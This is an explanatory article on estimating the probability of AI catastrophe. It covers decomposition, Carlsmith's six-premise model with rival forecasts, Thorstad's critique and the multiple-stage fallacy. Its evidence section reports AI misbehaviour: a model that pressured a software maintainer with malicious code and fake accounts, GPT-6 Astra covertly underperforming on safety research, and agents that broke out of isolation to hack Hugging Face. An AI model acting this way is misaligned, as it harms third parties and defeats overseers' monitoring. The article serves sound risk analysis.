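# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe step by step, and comparing it with nuclear war and pandemics

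## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the chance, usually stated as a percentage, that advanced artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, wipe it out, or permanently end human control over the future. AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and company executives all publish estimates. People who compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics want these estimates to help decide how to divide money among the risks. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. Many analysts instead use decomposition, which means splitting the question into smaller ones that are easier to judge, putting a probability on each, and combining the answers by a fixed rule.

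In the press and in conversation, the resulting number is called P(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several estimates: around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so these figures can't all be read as estimates of the same thing. Such a figure has no definite meaning until its author specifies the outcome, the period, the cause that counts as "AI", and the condition under which the figure holds.

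### Outcome, period, cause and condition

Forecasting studies often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects, but does not necessarily kill, about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza, which doesn't meet the forecasting studies' definition because it killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population at the time.

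An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. Extinction is the simplest case, but people disagree about whether to count disempowerment, in which humans permanently lose control over their own future whether or not they die. Grey and Segerie count it, along with a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Someone who thinks people might live fairly well under AI rule could reasonably leave disempowerment out. Their P(doom) will then be lower because they define doom more narrowly, even if they agree with Grey and Segerie about how AI works.

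The choice of outcome also affects which calculations we can do with the probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers begins by defining "x-risk" as extinction by AI only. He can then say that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation, because that is about 0.1% of everyone alive. The same calculation would be wrong for a probability of disempowerment, since many or all people might survive it.

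Extending the period that an estimate covers can only raise the probability. The period may end on a calendar date, such as 2100, or start from an event, as in "within ten years of building powerful AI". The second kind of estimate does not include a forecast of when powerful AI will be built.

Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse (people deliberately using AI to do harm), misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risk (damage that emerges as AI spreads through economies and governments, with no single party responsible). If a terrorist group used a chatbot to help design a pathogen, one analyst might count the deaths under AI, another under pandemics, and a third under both. Adding the third analyst's two totals would count those deaths twice.

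Finally, a forecast may depend on a condition. "A 20% chance of catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI" is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build human-level AI. Conditions about human behaviour affect a forecast as much as conditions about technology, and speakers leave them out more often. A forecast that assumes governments will step in can be far lower than one that assumes they won't, even when the two forecasters agree about everything else.

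### Degrees of belief about an event that can happen only once

A probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that the catastrophe will happen. Someone who gives a probability of 10% is as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which ten of every hundred balls are red. The probability for the urn also reflects the proportion of red balls in it, but there is no comparable collection of Earths in which to count catastrophes. The software engineer Jake Gold, who criticizes the practice of giving such numbers, accurately describes them as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026).

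Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives AI extinction a probability of 15% and AI existential catastrophe 10% over the same period has made a mistake, and seeing it requires no knowledge of AI.

Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong, and the usual test for that is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance will happen. Calibration can therefore be measured only over a set of forecasts, and a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first forecaster will have given 90% to what happened and the second 99%,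 so the evidence will favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

A probability of AI catastrophe can only be checked indirectly. A forecaster may have a good record on other questions, but those are mostly short-term and about ordinary events, and it is unclear how far the skill carries over. Breaking the estimate into steps helps a little, because some of the smaller questions, such as whether a certain kind of system will exist by a certain year, get an answer long before the final one does.

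### Two rules for combining probabilities

The chain rule covers events that must all happen. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by then if someone does. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%. With a third step C the product continues with P(C|A and B), so each new factor assumes that all the earlier steps have already come true. People find this hard to do. Asked about the third step, they tend to picture the world as it is now, when they should picture a world in which the first two steps have happened.

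Separate routes to the same outcome need a different rule, since any one of them is enough. If one route has probability a and another has probability b, and neither makes the other more or less likely, humanity avoids both with probability (1−a)(1−b). The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1−a)(1−b).

If an AI takeover has a probability of 10%, an engineered pandemic that AI made possible has a probability of 5%, and the two are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. Adding them gives 15%, because addition double-counts the cases where both happen. The error is small when the probabilities are small, but with 60% and 70%, addition gives an impossible 130% instead of 88%.

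The rule assumes that the routes are independent, but real routes may share causes. A reckless race between AI companies, for example, could raise both risks and make them more likely to occur together. The combined probability would then be below 14.5%, but never below the 10% probability of the more likely route. Adding the probabilities is exactly right when the routes are defined so that at most one can occur.

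### From a long period to a single year

Estimates come with different periods: a year, a decade, the rest of the century. To compare them, analysts often convert each to an annual hazard, the chance per year that yields the stated chance over the longer period. The conversion follows from the chain rule. If the hazard is h in every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The total probability P of a catastrophe somewhere in those years is then

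P = 1 − (1−h)^T,

and solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1−P)^(1/T).

A 10% chance of catastrophe over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 corresponds to a constant annual hazard of h = 1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14% a year. Dividing 10% by 74 gives nearly the same answer, but this approximation works only when the total probability P is small. A 50% chance over three years corresponds to a hazard of about 21% a year, while division gives 17%.

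The formula spreads the risk evenly over time. That is sensible for asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next, but it is often a bad assumption for AI, because the danger depends on machines that do not exist yet and on how people handle their arrival. Suppose the whole 10% falls in the 2030s, after which the world is either ruined or safe. The hazard is then about 1.05% a year in that decade, seven times the century's average of 0.14%, and zero in every other year. A planner who relied on the average would overestimate the time left to prepare.

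An analyst who is unsure of the hazard should also revise her estimate of it over time, even if the true hazard is constant. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 2% a year or zero. Her estimate for the first year is then 1%. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, zero becomes the more likely value, and her estimate for the next year should drop to about 0.5%.

### One researcher, several numbers

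Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, now heads the Alignment Research Center. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, and said the chance of doom was perhaps up to 50/50 shortly after AI reached human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported the interview under a headline giving a 50% chance, a broader claim than he had made. That year, after seeing people misread figures he had given on a podcast, he published a breakdown of his views.

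| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 figure | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

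"Powerful AI" here meant AI able to make human labour obsolete, and "most" meant more than half. Depending on what the questioner has in mind, his P(doom) was 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, all on the same day and without contradiction. The three parts of the 46% exclude one another, so he could add them. The chain rule is in the table as well: 11% out of 22% implies that he thought roughly half of takeovers would kill most people. (Only roughly, since the 22% had no deadline, though he put nearly all of it within the same ten years.)

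The 22% assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. With no effort at all he would have said about 50%, though he thought it quite unclear what "no effort" would mean. He also warned against taking any of the figures too exactly, writing that they had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. By that standard the difference between 20% and 22% is noise, but the difference between 22% and 46% is real because the outcome he put at 46% includes the one he put at 22%.

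In November 2026, opening a lecture series in Toronto, Christiano said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now, and in which anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and that the real figure was therefore lower.

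A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continued without precautions that slowed them down (transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

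The two 2026 figures are consistent. A 50% chance over three years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year, and Christiano said that much of the risk lay beyond the first twelve months, so the first-year figure should be lower. Comparing them with the 2023 figure is harder. The earlier 22% had no time limit and assumed realistic precautions, while the 50% covers three years and assumes full-speed development. He plainly thinks the danger is much closer than he did in 2023, but subtracting 22 from 50 doesn't show how much larger he thinks it has become.

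A summary can overstate what even a careful speaker said. The line under Wells's headline was that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that many deaths were reasonably likely in a takeover, and that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die. When there are many possible causes of death, the most likely one can still have a probability well under one half.

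### "More than 10% within the next decade"

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

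Hubinger's estimate is fairly precise for a forecast of this kind, since it specifies the outcome (everyone dies) and the period (ten years). But ">10%" sets only a minimum, so it is consistent with both 11% and 60%. Hubinger also didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, as the BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) points out, so it is unclear whether a war fought with AI-designed weapons would count or only an attack by the AI systems themselves. The condition is also missing. The figure could describe the future Hubinger expects, with whatever safety work and regulation that includes, or a future in which companies carry on as they are.

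Reporters filled some of these gaps themselves. Maxwell's opening sentence changes ">10%" to "10%" and adds "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. Fox Business's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) dropped the word "could". Hubinger probably meant the claim that way, but read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that it becomes able to. The next day, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calling a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". That version also omitted the time frame of a decade. A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

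A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if spread evenly. But Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and worried about later systems that improve themselves, which puts most of the danger towards the end of the decade. Christiano's 10%, given ten weeks later, was the probability, in a single year, of a takeover that some or most people might survive.

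## Multiplying a chain of steps: Carlsmith's six premises

Hubinger and Christiano did not give the reasoning a reader would need to check their estimates of 10% and even odds. Five years earlier, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written out his reasoning in full. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the danger into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Most later attempts to break the risk into steps follow his model.

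Carlsmith's 5% covers only the danger from AI systems that try to gain power. It leaves out people who misuse AI, and AI systems that cause harm without seeking power. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

### The systems the premises are about

Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

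- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Its model of the world is good enough to show it, fairly accurately, what it would gain from having more power over people and their surroundings.

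AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, doesn't qualify as an APS system because it plans its moves but models only the game. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it has no objective of its own that the plan serves. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition easy to meet. An APS system need not match humans at everything, and some APS systems would not be very dangerous. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder.

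Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is merely incompetent. Most misaligned behaviour isn't an existential threat. A program that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town over another could do a lot of harm, but people can switch it off. Carlsmith worries about systems that would resist being switched off, or that would gather money, computing power or influence that nobody meant them to have.

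### The premises and their product

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises, as the chain rule requires. The last column gives the chance that a premise and all those before it come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
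| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for example causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows, in total, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
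| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The 65% for the first premise was mainly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He also listed a few other forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolated from the computing power of the human brain, estimated a more than 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put 54% on machines matching human intelligence by 2040. A survey of AI researchers was less helpful because the median estimate for roughly the same event by 2066 was either more than 50% or as little as 3%, depending on the wording of the question.

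His main argument for the second premise is that planning is useful. Running a company or an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that can't do that can't do the job. He gave the premise a 20% chance of being false because many narrow programs might together do the same work without a planning agent. He also noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

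The third premise has the longest defence. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. For example, an AI trained to race a boat got points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects systems that score well but doesn't directly set their goals. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. A system that knows it is being tested also has a reason to behave well until it is deployed.

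Bad objectives would matter more if they led AI systems to seek power. Carlsmith expects that they would, because power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding.

Carlsmith gave this premise only 40%, partly because it concerns the circumstances a system actually meets, which developers can restrict. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power under any physically possible circumstances, but the premise doesn't use that stricter standard. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before anyone deployed them.

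For premise 4, Carlsmith imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees smarter than people. The chimps could design vaccines and win elections for their employers, and would behave well if properly fed and watched. He thought somebody would eventually give them real influence despite the danger, and that rivals would follow. Against the premise, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent that. He also expected smaller incidents, which he called warning shots, to come first and prompt a response.

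Going from a trillion dollars in damage to the loss of human control is another large step. The systems would need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and people would be trying to stop them, probably with AI of their own. Carlsmith noted that humanity has held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, but he pointed to climate change, where decades of warnings have not been enough. He gave premise 5 a 40% chance. He admitted he hadn't thought very much about premise 6.

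Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points to the total for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by systems built out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and the product ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%.

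The note doesn't specify which premises had changed, but only premise 3 or premise 5 could have raised the total above 10% by itself. If either premise 1 or premise 4 were certain and the others were unchanged, the product would be only 7.9%. Certainty about premise 2 or 6 would add even less. So unless premise 3 or 5 accounted for the whole increase, more than one premise must have changed.

### Other people's numbers for the same premises

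Several people have put their own figures on the six premises. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, both reviewed the report. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, answered the *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his figures before looking at Carlsmith's and published only the result, in the Alignment Newsletter (2021). Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited superforecasters, people with a documented record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The superforecasters' figures below are medians from the final round in May 2023.

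| Forecaster | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. High-impact failure | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Shah | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 3% |
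| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |

The stated total isn't always the product of the row. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he suspected that arguments with many steps push the answer down. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against a stated 1%. Part of this gap may be statistical, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the product of the six medians need not equal the median of everyone's products.

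Shah soon decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to "more like 4%". He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about the possible remedies, but called their disagreement tiny compared with the uncertainty.

Lifland's and the superforecasters' products differ by a factor of about 144, but they almost agree on the first three premises, which multiply to 44% for Lifland and 42% for the superforecasters. Both thought it fairly likely that people would be able to build these systems, would want to, and would find the dangerous kind much easier to build than the safe kind. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens after deployment. Premise 5 accounts for a factor of 16, premise 4 for 3.6 and premise 6 for 2.4.

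Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates were also close through premise 4. His imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and theirs imply about 10%. If that happened, the superforecasters gave humanity a 95% chance of stopping the problem before losing control, while Carlsmith gave it 60%.

On premise 6, the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith about how bad it would be for humans to lose control, not how likely that is. Their 40% therefore lowers the total without lowering the chance of losing control. With Carlsmith's 95% instead, their product would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

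The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of its arriving by then at 40%, which implies about a 2.4% chance that both happen. People who quote "1%" and "6%" may therefore be citing the same forecasters' answers to different questions.

### Which premise is worth studying

Halving any one factor in a product halves the result, whether the factor falls from 80% to 40% or from 4% to 2%. People who think in percentage points can easily miss that the effect depends on the ratio between the new value and the old one. Raising premise 5 from 5% to 10% doubles the total, while raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth, even though the second change is larger in percentage points.

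The premise most worth studying is therefore the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. In the table, premise 5 runs from 5% to 95%, a factor of 19, and premise 3 runs from 15% to 75%, a factor of 5. Premise 2 runs only from 80% to 90%, so settling it exactly would hardly change anybody's answer.

Several small changes in the same direction also compound quickly. Six premises at 61% each would give Carlsmith's 5.1%, while six at 46% would give 1% and six at 86% would give 40%. A forecaster who is somewhat more worried than Carlsmith at every step can therefore reach a total about eight times his. This is one reason to treat any such product as a rough estimate, arguably not reliable even to one significant digit.

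### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that some of the premises lack a good argument, whatever probability people assign to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he challenges the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems will take it", on which premises 3 and 4 both depend. Garfinkel had already traced the defence of premise 3 to the same step in his review.

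Thorstad separates three claims that are often all called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that humanity will permanently lose control if they succeed. He grants the first, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

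People usually try to close this gap by arguing that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough, since a system that values green tea a little too highly is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything. He thinks the familiar examples of training gone wrong fall far short of this, and that many involve very simple programs. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

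Alexander Turner and colleagues also published a mathematical argument in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down and stay in that state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach several states, each with its own reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the highest reward will land more often on one of the several states reachable from the room than on the shutdown state, so under most shuffles the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and conjectured that highly capable agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

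Thorstad has two good objections to using the theorem this way. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. The network offers more options than the room, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose to count sheep. If that reasoning is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it's wrong, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

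Thorstad's other objection is that training doesn't produce goals by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was ever close to being one.

Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and found partial support for it. Even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards keeping those desires and leaving less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a bias towards keeping options open, but argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to deal with.

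The best reply is that Carlsmith needs less than Thorstad asks him to prove. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power harmfully, in a world where many companies and governments deploy them with varying care. Premise 5 concerns their combined effect, so humanity could lose control to many systems even if none of them set out to rule the world. Human restraint is also less reassuring than it looks, since people leave power alone partly because it is hard to get. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Power may be much easier for a very capable AI to get.

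He had also anticipated the point about GPT-4o, writing that an advanced system will probably understand what people want and that the difficulty is making it pursue that for its own sake. A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute supports him. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Telling it during the task that the target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Good moral answers in conversation are therefore weak evidence of how a system will act when it has a task to finish.

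The reply doesn't refute Thorstad's central point that no incident so far shows an AI system willing to sacrifice human control of the world for its goal, and no theorem predicts one. But a gap in the argument for a premise doesn't make the premise very unlikely. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, so he already thought it more likely false than true. In his review of the report, Thorstad put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%, for an overall probability of 0.00002%. To justify figures that low, he would need strong evidence that safe systems will be easy to build. His evidence is that language models understand morality well and train on very broad data, which is less reassuring in light of the Mythos test.

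### Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on each premise

Premise 1 looks much stronger than it did in 2021. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo and Lifland both belong to that group, so this forecast isn't independent of the two highest rows in the table. But in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred.

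Faster progress also affects premise 3. Carlsmith was hopeful there partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had less than ten of those years. An estimate that updates premise 1 but keeps the 40% for premise 3 is therefore incomplete.

Companies now sell planning agents to the public, which bears on premise 2. In December 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers paying $20 a month access to Dots, personal agents that browse, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Meta's chief executive had said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its rival agent within six weeks. Most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the premise came from the possibility that narrow tools would do all the work, which now seems less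 likely. These products aren't necessarily APS systems, but they show how much customers want software that plans and acts.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that current models learn by imitating human text and don't behave as the classic arguments predicted. Some training also works better than a pessimist would have expected. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test fell to about zero.

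OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports a more worrying result. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the researchers described the work as improving AI capabilities, but about 10% when they described matching tasks as safety research. Its responses didn't disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. This is close to premise 3, which describes a system that looks good enough to use but has a hidden problem with its objectives, though doing poor work in secret is far from seeking power. Testing does sometimes stop a release, as Carlsmith expected. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short in alignment tests.

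The clearest case of AI systems seeking access that nobody had given them came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

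The motive matters for Thorstad's objection. The agents apparently sought access to other people's computers because it looked useful for their task, not because they wanted power for its own sake. This is what instrumental convergence predicts. But the break-in doesn't fulfil premise 4, because it happened during testing and did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. It fits what Carlsmith called a warning shot, and OpenAI also called it one.

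Warning shots matter to premises 4 and 5 mainly because of how people respond to them. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who put the total above 77%, predicted that developers would keep deploying risky systems after a warning, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of his review. The response so far has been real but modest. California sued OpenAI in November, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though not because of any incident. Members of Congress had proposed three major bills by early December and passed none of them. There is no evidence yet on whether people could regain control from systems capable of far more damage. Disagreement on that question explains why the superforecasters put premise 5 at 5% and Lifland put it at 80%.

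No incident of this kind can settle premise 6. Carlsmith accepted that sharing power with AI systems might one day be right, but objected to people losing power without choosing to. How much worse that loss would make the future depends on what one values.

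## Checking whether the way of splitting has biased the answer

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Nate Soares's over 77% reflects different beliefs about AI. But Soares also blames the method in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). He thinks people who split a catastrophe into many steps, and try to sound reasonably uncertain about each one, tend to get an answer that is much too low.

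### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which makes 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets had Trump at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

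A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's mistake was probably in the odds he gave the later stages. A candidate who has already won four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind in August, and should get better odds for the rest.

Arbital lists other habits that push the product down. People avoid probabilities close to 1 because they sound overconfident. They forget that there may be a way around a stage: Trump collected enough delegates that the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened. And a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. Even high probabilities shrink quickly when there are many of them:

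| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

If each of six steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all six is 53%. The multiplication is correct, but people enter the wrong numbers, mostly because they don't adjust each estimate enough for the earlier steps having happened.

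Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or recklessly. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 30% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a reckless one. The probability of catastrophe is the average over the two worlds, 0.5 × 0.3^6 + 0.5 × 0.9^6, or about 27%. Once the first step has happened, the forecaster should think the world is probably reckless, so the second step gets 75%, the third 84% and the sixth almost 90%. A forecaster who instead gives every step 60%, the average of 30% and 90%, will get 4.7%, which is too low by a factor of nearly six.

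Soares argues that "reasonable uncertainty" pushes a six-step estimate towards 1 in 64 and a three-step estimate towards 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, which made Soares suspect that the method had produced it. This is weak evidence, since a sincere and well-founded estimate could easily fall in that range too. Soares's test on himself is more informative. His quick figures for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then put figures on all six of Carlsmith's premises and got 69%. The longer chain lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for this bias, but that explains very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77%.

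### Carlsmith's checks and his reply

Carlsmith had seen the problem coming. His report warns that readers may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, that extra premises may lower the total simply because people dislike very high probabilities, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. To guard against the first two, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, the capable planning systems he worries about (65%).
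- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
- The dangerous ones disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

These probabilities multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the original six premises. The 35% is lower than the 40% he gave the matching premise in the original because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build such systems. Without those incentives, fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying.

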